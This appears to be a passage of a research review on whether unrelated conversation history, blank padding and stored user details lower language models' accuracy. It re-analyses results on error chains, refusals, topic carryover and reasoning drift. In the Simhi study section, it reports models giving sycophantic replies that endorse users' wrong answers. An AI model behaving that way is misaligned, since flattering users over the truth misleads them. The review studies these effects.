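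Average losses may also understate how many answers change. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that, across many models and datasets, added context helps on some questions and hurts on others, which overall accuracy does not show. Accuracy on GPQA could therefore fall by one point while a much larger share of answers flip between right and wrong. The paper also reports that the affected questions mostly differ from model to model.

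### Hard questions and plain facts

GPQA is a test of difficult science, and much of it calls for reasoning as well as recall. Easier questions seem to suffer less. Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 olympiad maths problems 50 times each, with and without added Shakespeare text, and found the losses concentrated on problems that the models already found medium or hard. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on school maths problems with an extra sentence. Once the analysis excluded sentences that had some bearing on the problem, the drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from zero. The same August 2024 version of GPT-4o lost seven points after 4,000 tokens of chat. One sentence is much less than 4,000 tokens, but the contrast fits the idea that irrelevant text mainly affects answers that were already uncertain. If so, recall of well-known facts, such as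 the date of the Suez Canal, should be fairly safe.

A result from November 2026 seems to contradict this. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model without chat training, describes a test in which documents that didn't contain the answer cut scores on factual questions by 30% to 40%. But the prompt first showed the model four worked examples whose documents did contain the answer. These examples taught the model to look for answers in the documents, which may explain some of the drop. The documents also weren't chat. No published test seems to have put real, unrelated conversations before simple factual questions on a model released in 2026.

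## Filler turns and blank padding before a question

In the NatWest experiment, 64,000 tokens of novels did less harm than the same length of real chat, but the content of novels might still distract a model. To test length by itself, researchers have filled the space before a question with procedural remarks, runs of spaces, or text hidden from the model.

### Twenty procedural turns before a yes-or-no question

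Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, used 999 questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. One asks whether ethanol takes more energy to make than it produces. Models could answer yes, no or "I don't know". The question came either alone or as the last turn of a conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns were of four kinds:

- Procedural confirmations, such as a request to confirm that the model will read the question carefully.
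- Requests to explain related terms, such as "biofuels" before the ethanol question.
- The same requests about vague terms, which the researchers invented by adding acronyms to related words.
- Misleading hints, which built on the vague terms. If the right answer was yes, the user had the model write a note promising not to say "Yes" just to please.

The procedural turns are the closest to a benign digression because they don't mention the question's subject. The table shows their results, with the fresh-chat baseline in the first column of figures and regression coefficients in the others.

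| Model | Right / wrong / "I don't know" in a fresh chat | Right against wrong: shift, trend | "I don't know" against wrong: shift, trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% / 19% / 10% | -0.322, +0.085 | +0.539, +0.046 |
| Phi-4-mini | 61% / 38% / 1% | -0.341, +0.043 | +2.631, +0.043 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% / 44% / 42% | +0.947, +0.115 | -0.024, -0.029 |

All the coefficients are statistically significant except DeepSeek's -0.024. For right answers they fit together like this:

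log(right / wrong) = fresh-chat value + shift + trend × length

A positive trend means the model gave more right answers for each wrong one as the conversation grew. In a fresh chat, Qwen2.5 gave 3.8 right answers for each wrong one. Its shift of -0.322 multiplies that ratio by e^-0.322, or 0.72, lowering it to about 2.7. Its trend of +0.085 then raises the ratio by about 9% for each unit of length.

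The paper doesn't define the unit of length. If it were one turn, Qwen2.5 would pass its fresh-chat ratio by the fourth turn. But Neergaard and colleagues describe the procedural turns as harmful to Qwen2.5 at first and beneficial by turn 21, so they probably centred or rescaled the variable. The signs of the coefficients are therefore more useful than their sizes.

The missing unit matters most for Phi-4, which started lower but improved as the chat got longer. If the unit is one that fits the account of Qwen2.5, Phi-4 would have finished at roughly its fresh-chat ratio or below it. Its improvement therefore doesn't show that a long procedural chat is better than none.

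DeepSeek improved immediately and continued to improve. At baseline, however, it was right less than a quarter of the time when it didn't abstain, compared with half for random guessing. Lack of knowledge can't explain accuracy below chance. The model may have been biased towards the wrong answer, or the scoring may have counted replies in an unexpected format as wrong.

The procedural turns could have fixed a problem of this kind, because they contain instructions to rely on widely accepted facts, not to guess, and (in the longer conversations) to begin the final reply with one of the three permitted answers. A 21-turn conversation contains about four times as many of these instructions as a 6-turn one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of more instructions.

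### Why "I don't know" needs its own count

The ratio of right to wrong answers leaves out abstentions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. After some filler, it gets 45 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on the other 40. The ratio doubles from 1.5 to 3, but the share of right answers falls from 60% to 45%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. Accuracy alone would show the fall in right answers but not the larger fall in wrong ones.

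Something similar happened to Phi-4, whose shift of +2.631 means that its ratio of abstentions to wrong answers rose by a factor of about 14. The instruction not to guess may have contributed, but it can't be the only cause, since Phi-4 also abstained more after the other three kinds of turn, which had no such instruction.

The misleading turns had a different effect on Qwen2.5. As those conversations grew longer, it gave fewer right answers for each wrong one (a trend of -0.015) and abstained less (-0.069). This is Neergaard and colleagues' main safety concern, because a user is less likely to question a confident wrong answer. The loss of accuracy was modest. If a unit of length is one turn, the ratio of right to wrong answers fell by about 20% between turns 6 and 21. Qwen2.5's abstentions fell about as quickly after related terms and vague terms, so only the loss of accuracy was specific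 to the misleading turns. Phi-4 and DeepSeek abstained more as the misleading conversations grew.

### Two hundred turns of distraction

A much longer experiment tested memory for facts given in the chat, not knowledge the model already had. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave each model 12 facts and rules at the start, such as a project's codename. Every later turn contained 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of which contradicted the facts. The model then had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the facts.

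GPT-4o still had all 12 facts right when the researchers stopped its run at turn 142 for lack of time. A DeepSeek model had all 12 right through turn 200. When the user tried to change the codename from AlphaStarFish to BetaFish, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification.

This test of memory was easier than it appears. The models often restated the facts in their summaries, so they could copy them from a recent reply instead of finding them 200 turns back. They may even have had to rely on those copies, because 200 turns of that size come to between 80,000 and 160,000 words, and Ma and Liu only assumed that DeepSeek's input limit was large enough. The experiment shows that a model can retain facts it keeps repeating, even in a chat full of noise, but not whether it would still answer an unrelated question correctly.

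### Thousands of spaces

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to lengthen the prompt without adding content. They split short problems into the information and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of padding between them. The problems came from tests of arithmetic, coding and general knowledge, including MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

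In one study, researchers first used essays as padding and checked separately whether the models could still find the problem. Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. The researchers then replaced the essays with spaces. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model correctly stated that x2 was 100, then concluded that it couldn't find x3 because it didn't have the value of x2.

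The researchers also put all the spaces before the whole problem, which is closer to asking a question after an unrelated chat than splitting the problem in two is. Scores still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral-7B.

The larger commercial models mostly did better, although the researchers tested them only with the split problems. With 30,000 spaces in the middle, GPT-4o lost 1 point on MMLU and 7 on school maths, while Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9 on MMLU and gained 6.2 on maths. Claude was the exception. Its MMLU score fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%, which is well below chance, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

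Finally, Du and colleagues masked the padding in the two open models. The models could then attend only to the problem, but the padding still took up positions, leaving a large gap in the middle of the problem. Llama's MMLU score fell by 21.1 points with 30,000 masked tokens. The researchers conclude that length alone hurts performance, even without distracting text.

One of the paper's results makes this hard to accept. On the coding test, Llama lost 50 points with masked padding but only 19.4 with visible spaces. If masking removes the remaining distraction, it should do less harm than spaces.

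### Ordinary text as a control

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) followed up on this problem by comparing masked text with the same text left visible. Small open models had to find one statement, such as a secret code for "the river", in a long input. Visible neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B at up to 32,000 tokens, but masking that text lowered its score by 46 points. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps that masking leaves between positions, which a model never encounters in training. If so, the drop would come from the unfamiliar form of the input rather than its length.

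Attention works in a way that could make neutral text cheap. The share of attention that goes to the relevant statement is

a = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(s_j))

where s is the statement's attention score and the s_j are the scores of everything else. Suppose, to simplify, that the statement is a single token. If its score is 12 higher than that of each of 32,000 filler tokens, it still receives 84% of the attention. A single rival with the same score would cut its share to about half. In Liu's tests, statements in the same format as the relevant one reduced accuracy to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the damage came from statements that gave a different code for the same word.

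Finding a code in the input is different from answering a question from knowledge, so Liu's smaller test on MMLU is more relevant here. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored as follows with 4,096 tokens of padding:

| Padding | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked text | 53.9% |
| Visible spaces | 36.0% |

Spaces did far more harm than words, though not at 2,048 tokens. Thousands of consecutive spaces are probably almost as unusual in training data as masked gaps, so blank padding is a poor stand-in for a long but harmless chat. Length could still affect accuracy on knowledge questions. Liu didn't test neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, and used only one model larger than 3 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter model in the masking test.

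Experiments with newer models conflict on whether the length of the added text or its content matters more. *MUDDLE* (2026) placed extra documents around the one a question was about. Random documents left gpt-5-mini near its baseline, while documents of the same length on a similar topic lowered its performance more, though the effect was small. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) suggests that length matters more. It cut inputs from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping the share of highly distracting documents fixed at 20%, 50% or 80%. Performance varied with length, and the three curves largely overlapped. Shortening the input also removed distracting documents, but if their number were what mattered, the 20% and 80% curves should have been further apart.

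Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, controlled for length inside conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In sharded tasks, where the instructions are split across several turns, they replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the original length. Scores rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the short version and by 0.068 with the long one. The 95% range for the difference between the two versions runs from -0.039 to +0.035, so the test could have missed a length effect of a few hundredths. The inputs were also much shorter than in the padding experiments.

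### Small amounts of filler

The content of earlier text can affect an answer even when the text is very short. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested models without chat training by putting a word or sentence before prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". "Computers are useful" lowered the score for "Berlin" by 1.1. If the scores of all other words stayed the same, that would cut the odds of "Berlin" to about a third of their previous value, which could still leave it as the top answer. The word "Calculator" lowered the score by only 0.2, and a sentence giving the capital of France raised it by 1.8, presumably because it showed the model what kind of answer to give.

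Extra turns about the task itself can also reduce accuracy. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) added neutral clarifications to tasks already spread over several turns. The clarifications changed neither the task nor the right answer, but accuracy fell by a further 4.43 percentage points on average across eight models. Because they discussed the task, they don't count as unrelated conversation.

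Meaningless filler sometimes improves accuracy. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) inserted a run of slashes between a model's standing instructions and a maths question. All six models improved on both tests, though often only slightly. Qwen-2.5-32B's score rose from 81.3 to 81.7 on one test and from 17.6 to 22.8 on the other. The researchers suggest that the slashes help reasoning by shifting activity in the network's first layer. They also found that the effect depends on the filler's type, length and position, so some of the gain may come from choosing filler that happened to work.

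### Why the BoolQ and padding results differ

The BoolQ conversations were probably much shorter than the padded inputs. Twenty brief requests and confirmations might total one or two thousand tokens, compared with up to 30,000 in the experiments by Du and colleagues. The BoolQ conversations also looked like ordinary chat, which these models have seen in training, and the question was never split up.

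More importantly, unlike the blank padding, the procedural turns included instructions on how to answer. The benefit of these instructions may have outweighed any harm from the extra length, especially for DeepSeek, which had the most room to improve. The scoring also differed. A model could improve its ratio of right to wrong answers on BoolQ by becoming more cautious, but the padding experiments gave no credit for declining to answer.

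The BoolQ study also asked for one-word answers, so it couldn't detect the shorter reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues found in newer models. That effect did grow with the length of the added text. In their test of nearly finished reasoning, 128 tokens of Shakespeare raised the share of early stops by 5 percentage points, while 16,000 tokens raised it by 25.

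## Whether one wrong answer makes the next more likely

Most of the histories in these experiments came from answer keys, novels, filler or other people's chats. A real history contains the model's own answers, some of them wrong. A model that has just given the wrong year for the Suez Canal might be more likely to get the next question wrong, even if that question is about football. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an effect like this within a single long task, though not in Qwen3 models that reason before answering.

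In *Old Habits Die Hard*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect between separate questions. They tracked three behaviours: hallucination (here, any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal, and sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear).

### Twenty questions in a row

The researchers built artificial conversations from existing question sets. TriviaQA and Natural Questions supplied questions with short factual answers, and SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer supplied requests that a model might refuse. In the sycophancy questions, the user proposes an answer and asks whether the model agrees. In one version, a user who claims to be usually wrong proposes the right answer, and in the other, a user who claims to be an expert proposes a wrong answer.

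The researchers took up to 5,000 questions from each set and ordered them so that neighboring questions were similar. A small model converted each question, together with its correct answer, into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Starting from one question, a program repeatedly picked the most similar question not yet used. Each conversation consisted of 20 consecutive questions from this list. The model being tested answered them in order, with its earlier answers in its input. For comparison, the researchers also built conversations from a shuffled list, so that each question was usually unrelated to the one before.

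The researchers ran 100 conversations per question set on each of three open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A program marked the answers by matching text. The researchers checked 900 of its labels by hand and found that about 6.5% were wrong. In one case, the model correctly named the three countries of the Triple Entente, but the program marked the answer wrong because the answer key listed them in a different order.

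### The trace of a two-state chain

Simhi and colleagues treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. There are two states, such as "right" and "wrong", and the researchers counted how often each followed the other. These are the averages for the three open models with the questions in order of similarity:

| Question set | Behaviour | Rate after the same behaviour | Rate otherwise | Trace |
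|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Wrong answer | 44% | 32% | 1.12 |
| Natural Questions | Wrong answer | 74% | 62% | 1.13 |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal | 90% | 33% | 1.57 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal | 89% | 30% | 1.59 |
| Sycophancy, user right | Sycophantic reply | 55% | 23% | 1.33 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong | Sycophantic reply | 25% | 11% | 1.14 |

The trace is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state. On TriviaQA, a wrong answer followed a wrong answer 44% of the time and a right answer followed a right answer 68% of the time, so the trace is 0.44 + 0.68 = 1.12. If the last answer made no difference, the trace would be exactly 1. The excess over 1 is the gap between the two error rates:

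trace − 1 = P(wrong | last wrong) − P(wrong | last right) = 0.44 − 0.32 = 0.12

In a chain of this kind, each further turn multiplies the gap by its value after the first turn. The gap is 12 percentage points after one turn and 0.12², or about 1.4 points, after two, so a mistake early in a long chat would have almost no effect on the answers near the end. For refusals, the gap is nearly 60 points after one turn and about 33 after two, and it takes about nine turns to fall below one point.

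The trace measures the effect of one answer on the next better than either probability alone. On Natural Questions, the models got 74% of questions wrong after an error, only slightly more than the roughly 70% they got wrong overall. Simhi and colleagues cite this dataset as a case where errors strongly reinforce errors, presumably because of the 74%.

They also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, on ordered questions, excluding refusals. The traces were 1.02 and 1.04 on TriviaQA, and 1.14 and 1.10 on Natural Questions. With about 1,900 pairs of consecutive answers per model, the standard error of a gap is at least about two points, so the TriviaQA results are hard to distinguish from no effect.

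### The angle between internal states

Simhi and colleagues could also examine the internal states of the open models. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. They recorded the hidden state at the first token of each answer, 85% of the way through the layers. They then averaged the states separately for answers that showed a behaviour and answers that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. A large angle means the network represents the two kinds of answer very differently.

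The project page of Simhi and colleagues reports average angles of 52° and 42° for the two refusal sets, 22° and 25° for the two sycophancy sets, and 11° for both sets of factual questions. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, the angle and the trace had a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The researchers describe a large angle as a "geometric trap" that holds the model in its current behaviour.

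The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The 18 points cluster by behaviour, so much of the correlation comes from refusals being high on both measures and factual errors being low on both. The large angles for refusals may also simply reflect their opening words. Refusals tend to start with words like "I'm sorry", which other replies rarely do, whereas right and wrong trivia answers both tend to start with a name or a date. A hidden state taken at the first token would reflect that difference whether or not the behaviour persisted.

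A second internal measure is how far a model's hidden state rotates when its behaviour changes between consecutive answers. The state usually rotated by less than the full angle, and Simhi and colleagues interpret the shortfall as a remnant of the earlier behaviour. On TriviaQA it rotated only about half of the full angle, compared with 74% to 94% for refusals. By this measure factual errors should persist more than refusals, but the traces show the opposite, and the researchers acknowledge that these results are mixed.

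### What shuffling the topics changed

Shuffling the questions nearly eliminated the effect. The TriviaQA trace fell from 1.12 to 1.01, so the error rate after a wrong answer was only about one percentage point higher than after a right one. The refusal traces fell from 1.57 and 1.59 to 1.09 and 1.04. The angles stayed about the same, so the network still represented refusing and complying very differently. But a refusal no longer made the next one much more likely, so a large angle can't be enough to trap a model.

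In another version, each question was similar to the one just before it but not to the one before that. The correlation between trace and angle was 0.79, as strong as when the questions were fully ordered. So the similarity of neighbouring questions seems to matter much more than whether the whole conversation stays on one subject.

The shuffled result is the one that applies to unrelated turns. It suggests that a model that gets a question about a canal wrong is hardly any more likely to get an unrelated question about football wrong. However, the average over three models has a 95% range of roughly 2.5 points either way, so the test could have missed an effect of two or three points. Every turn was also a trivia question, so the topic changed but the task didn't. Earlier turns about recipes or tax forms might have a different effect.

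The small refusal effect that remained is probably real, at least for SORRY-Bench, because its nine-point gap is several times the likely sampling error. But the later requests were also ones that a model might properly refuse, so the experiment doesn't show that refusing a harmful request makes a model less likely to answer an ordinary factual question.

A trace of 1 is also consistent with a history that lowers accuracy. If every history lowered accuracy by ten points, whether or not the earlier answers were right, the error rate would be the same after a right answer as after a wrong one, and the trace would be 1. The study has no fresh-chat baseline, so it can't detect such a loss.

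Another of its results suggests that the conversation history did change some answers. Some questions appeared in more than one conversation, and Llama gave both right and wrong answers to about 10% of the repeated TriviaQA questions when the topics were shuffled and 9% when they were ordered. Llama always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes, though some may be only changes in wording that the marking program failed to recognise. The errors seem to depend on the earlier conversation but have little to do with whether the previous answer was correct.

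### Hard questions next to hard questions

The 12-point gap on ordered questions could also arise because similar questions tend to be about equally hard. A model with little knowledge of medieval popes will get several questions about them wrong, even if it answers each in a fresh chat. Ordering questions by similarity puts these errors next to each other.

A simple calculation shows that this could explain the whole gap. Suppose the conversations are of two kinds, equally common. In one kind the questions are easy and the model gets 20% wrong, and in the other they are hard and it gets 53% wrong. Each answer is independent of the ones before. Over all conversations, the chance that both of two consecutive answers are wrong is

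(0.20² + 0.53²) / 2 = 0.160

The overall error rate is 36.5%, so the error rate after a wrong answer is 0.160 / 0.365, or 44%. After a right answer it is (0.365 − 0.160) / 0.635, or 32%. These match the TriviaQA figures, even though the history has no influence on the answers here. The rates differ because a wrong answer makes it more likely that the conversation is a hard one.

Research on routing, or choosing the best model for each question, supports the assumption that difficulty clusters. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, measured a question's difficulty by the share of models that could answer it, with no chat history involved. They found that a question was closer in difficulty to its ten nearest neighbours than to other questions from the same subject group, by 4% on one collection of tests and 25% on another. Differences between subjects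 would add to this clustering. Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, likewise found that models performed less alike on two questions the further apart the questions' embeddings were, with correlations between −0.815 and −0.875. Neither study used TriviaQA, so they don't show how much of the 12 points is due to clustering.

Shuffling can't separate the two explanations, because it scatters the hard questions and breaks up the topics at the same time. The trace would fall to about 1 after shuffling even if history had no influence. Simhi and colleagues also found that the answer two or three turns back helped to predict the next one, even when the most recent answer was known. They take this as a sign that the influence of history lasts for several turns, but clusters of hard questions would produce the same pattern, since two errors in a row are stronger evidence of a hard subject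 than one.

To settle the matter, researchers could ask every question alone in a fresh chat, then put the marks in the order of the original conversations. The trace of that sequence would measure only clustering. If it were 1.12, clustering alone could explain the gap; if it were 1.00, clustering would explain none of it. The same run would also provide the missing fresh-chat baseline and the flip rate. Simhi and colleagues don't report such a run.

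### The same question after a right and a wrong answer

They do report a partial control, for Llama only. They cut each question set to 200 questions, so that the same questions came up in many conversations, and kept only the questions that had appeared both after an answer that showed the behaviour and after one that didn't. This holds question difficulty constant.

On TriviaQA, the error rate was 2.7 percentage points higher after a wrong answer than after a right one. This is much smaller than the 12-point figure, although that figure is an average across three models on a larger pool of questions. The published TriviaQA percentages are consistent with a sample of 37 questions or a multiple of 37. If the sample had 37 questions, a single answer accounts for the whole gap. On Natural Questions, the gap was 3.4 points.

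The gaps for refusal were also much smaller, at 17 points on SORRY-Bench and 5 on Do-Not-Answer, compared with nearly 60 in the main experiment. This suggests that refusals followed one another largely because similar requests came next to each other. The gaps for sycophancy shrank less, from 33 points to 20 when the user was right and from 14 to 13 when the user was wrong.

Even these gaps don't isolate the effect of the last answer, because the researchers didn't control whether it was right or wrong. Something earlier in the conversation could have caused both errors. A better test changes the earlier answers but keeps the questions the same. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark of patients' questions and follow-ups, does this by replacing the model's earlier replies with verified answers from physicians. If a model still does worse on later questions, its own earlier mistakes can't be the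 cause.

An older experiment did the opposite by planting errors. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) selected questions that three small open models had answered correctly in all six attempts. Before each question, they placed three randomly chosen questions with false answers, such as "helium" for the element with the symbol H. On TriviaQA, the models then got 10.6% to 18.3% of the questions wrong, compared with 4.0% to 5.3% when the prompt instead contained an instruction to be factual and one example. The prompts therefore also differed in instruction and number of examples, but the increase is large, and the difficulty of the questions can't explain it.

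False answers can therefore lead to errors on unrelated questions, which seems to conflict with the trace of 1.01 for shuffled trivia. But the planted errors were a much stronger signal. All the examples were wrong, and some of the questions were very easy, so a model could infer that wrong answers were wanted. In the shuffled conversations, an error was usually an ordinary mistake among mostly correct answers, and the model may have been unable to recognise it.

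## Old topics and old personal details carried into new questions

An unrelated history can also cause errors more directly through topic carryover, in which the model uses something from an old topic to answer a question on a new one. One example is giving 1914, the year the Panama Canal opened, as the opening year of the Suez Canal after a chat about Panama. Another is the distance measure that a model copied from old UMAP code into new t-SNE code. To avoid such errors, a model has to detect that the subject has changed and that the earlier turns are no longer relevant.

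### Two conversations joined together

*Beyond Continuity*, a 2026 paper by Sinha, Steck and colleagues at Netflix, tested whether ten models could do this. The researchers joined the opening turns of one conversation to the opening turns of another, so they knew exactly where the subject changed. The conversations came from TopiOCQA, in which people ask a series of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer, and Multi-Session Chat, in which people with set personas make small talk.

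At every user message after the first, the model had to write a short answer, label the message as a new topic or a continuation, and list the earlier messages that were relevant to it. At the join between the two conversations, the list should be empty. The over-carry rate is the share of joins at which it isn't:

over-carry rate = (joins where the model lists at least one earlier message) / (all joins)

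The table gives this rate for each model, with and without a cue phrase such as "switching gears" at the start of the new topic.

| Model | TopiOCQA | TopiOCQA with cue | Small talk | Small talk with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
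| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| o3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Phi-4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

On factual questions, six models almost never listed an old message, while the other four listed one at 45% to 88% of the joins. Every model did worse on small talk, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, whose rate rose from near zero to 0.31.

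Some of the extra carryover in small talk may be reasonable. The researchers count every earlier message as irrelevant because it came from a different conversation, but in the model's input all the messages appear to come from one user. If that user has mentioned a sick dog and then changes the subject to weekend plans, the dog may well affect those plans.

Cue phrases roughly halved the small-talk rate for the four reasoning models (o3, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek). They made little difference to the four models that carried over the most, and Gemma's rate on factual questions went up.

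### Noticing a change of subject

A model might list old messages because it hasn't noticed the change of subject, or it might notice and list them anyway. The published scores make it possible to estimate which. For each of the two labels, Sinha and colleagues report an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

Each session had one join, among about nine scored messages for TopiOCQA and seven for small talk. If the scores pool all sessions, the number of joins a model detected can be calculated from the two F1 scores. By this calculation, GPT-4o mini detected about 93% of the joins in small talk, yet it listed an old message at every one of them. o3 missed roughly 30% of the joins, close to its over-carry rate of 31%. With cue phrases, it missed about 13% and its over-carry rate was 18%. So o3, unlike GPT-4o mini, may have carried messages over mainly when it missed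 the change.

The calculation also casts doubt on Phi-4's near-perfect rate on factual questions. Sinha and colleagues describe Phi-4 as missing many changes of subject, but its scores imply that it detected nearly all of them and also wrongly flagged about 40% of the other messages. A model that labeled every message a new topic and listed no earlier messages would have an over-carry rate of zero. The rate does not penalize dropping messages that the model still needs, which the researchers acknowledge is harder to measure.

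In another version of the test, the researchers moved the join to different points between the 2nd and the 20th user message. F1 for new topics fell as the join came later, and they conclude that later changes are harder to detect. But part of this fall is automatic, because a later join leaves more ordinary messages before it that a model can wrongly flag. A model that catches every join and wrongly flags one ordinary message in ten has an F1 of 0.91 with two ordinary messages per session and 0.53 with 18. The researchers also say GPT-4o caught fewer of the later joins, which is some evidence of a real effect. The over-carry rate fluctuated instead of rising steadily.

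These figures don't measure wrong answers, because Sinha and colleagues didn't score the answers the models wrote. They point out that a model can spot a new topic and still answer wrongly. A model can also answer correctly and then list irrelevant messages. For example, it could correctly give 1869 for Suez and then list a message about Panama as relevant. The prompt asked for the answer first and the list last, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand had already answered when it made the list.

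### Personal details from earlier sessions

Many chatbots now save details about a user and add them to the input of later chats, so even a new conversation can include material from earlier ones. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) compared how well people and models judged whether a stored preference was relevant to a request. When a single stated preference should have been ignored, people ignored it 86% of the time and the models 6% to 38% of the time. More capable base models did worse. Like the over-carry rate, these figures measure judgements about relevance, not the accuracy of answers.

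Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, looked at the reasoning that models write before they answer. The researchers, at Amazon, collected 422 questions that involve a trade-off and have no single right answer, such as how to handle a dispute or whether some behaviour was fair. Human annotators checked that the answers didn't depend on who was asking. The models answered each question alone and then again with one of three kinds of text in front:

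- Content-free openings, such as a blank space, an ellipsis or "Uh,".
- Personal details in ten categories, such as "I have a distinctive nose" or "I am middle class".
- Descriptions of major life events, several sentences long. In one, the user's spouse died eight months ago and the user is finding it hard to decide what to do with the belongings.

Another model then assigned each step of the reasoning to one of 11 kinds of value, such as "Cultural respect and tradition". This turns a piece of reasoning into a short sequence of labels. The researchers line up the sequences with and without the added text in the order that gives the fewest mismatches, letting one step match several if necessary. Their main measure is

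drift = mismatches in the best alignment / length of the longer sequence

If all three steps appeal to respect in the original, but the last appeals to equity after the added text, the drift is 1/3.

A model's answers drift somewhat even when the question is unchanged, so the researchers used that drift as their baseline. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, content-free openings raised drift by 11.3%, which was not statistically significant. Personal details raised it by 30% to 50%, and life events by 77.8%. All ten categories of personal detail had a significant effect on all four models tested. The effects on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 were about half as large as those on Sonnet and the small model Qwen3-4B. Transgender identity and disability were usually among the three categories with the largest effects.

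The controls don't show whether personal details matter more than other irrelevant statements. "Uh," differs from "I have a distinctive nose" both because it isn't about the user and because it doesn't state anything. An irrelevant sentence about something else, such as the weather, would separate these two differences, but the experiment doesn't include one. The life events are also much longer than the other texts, and some of them could reasonably change the advice a person needs.

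One of the paper's examples is the question "Was I wrong for asking my new neighbor whether her African children were adopted?" Without a stored detail, a model answered yes. When the user had also described themselves as conventionally attractive, it answered that they were not necessarily wrong. Its reasoning changed little, consisting both times of warnings that the question was sensitive and might seem intrusive. Yet all three labels switched, from respect and tradition to emotional connection, the maximum possible drift, so the labels can evidently exaggerate a change in the reasoning. A single pair of answers also can't show that the detail caused the new verdict, since a model may answer a question like this differently on a second attempt.

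In a clearer case of carryover, a user with a distinctive nose asked how to gently suggest that a man with thinning hair shave his head. The model proposed complimenting the man on his "unique features", apparently attributing the user's distinctive nose to him. This is a poor answer but not a factual error.

### When the question has a right answer

Drift in reasoning is not evidence of lower accuracy. Fang and colleagues chose questions without right answers. They report that the final replies often remained plausible, although human raters found them less helpful. Rodionov and colleagues had already found that unrelated text could shorten a model's reasoning by more than half with almost no loss of accuracy.

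Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested accuracy directly in *Who's Asking?* by putting descriptions of the user before factual questions. They drew the descriptions at random from a large collection, so most had nothing to do with the question. One described an aspiring shipbroker and another a professional swimmer from Colombia. The researchers also gave the models a standing instruction to be objective and answer the question. The table shows percent accuracy without and with a random description on TriviaQA, GPQA and PubMedQA, three of the five question sets. PubMedQA consists of medical research questions to answer with yes, no or maybe.

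| Model | TriviaQA | GPQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 87.6 → 60.0 | 31.2 → 27.6 | 40.2 → 18.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 89.5 → 88.3 | 36.9 → 34.2 | 45.0 → 36.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 92.8 → 92.3 | 54.7 → 54.0 | 53.2 → 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 78.5 → 78.4 | 30.8 → 31.4 | 48.0 → 39.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.1 → 88.3 | 63.6 → 63.1 | 49.4 → 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3 → 93.3 | 62.6 → 60.4 | 45.1 → 41.8 |

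Sonnet 3, the oldest Claude model tested, lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on TriviaQA, while the other five models hardly changed. All six models lost accuracy on PubMedQA. None of the differences on GPQA was statistically significant.

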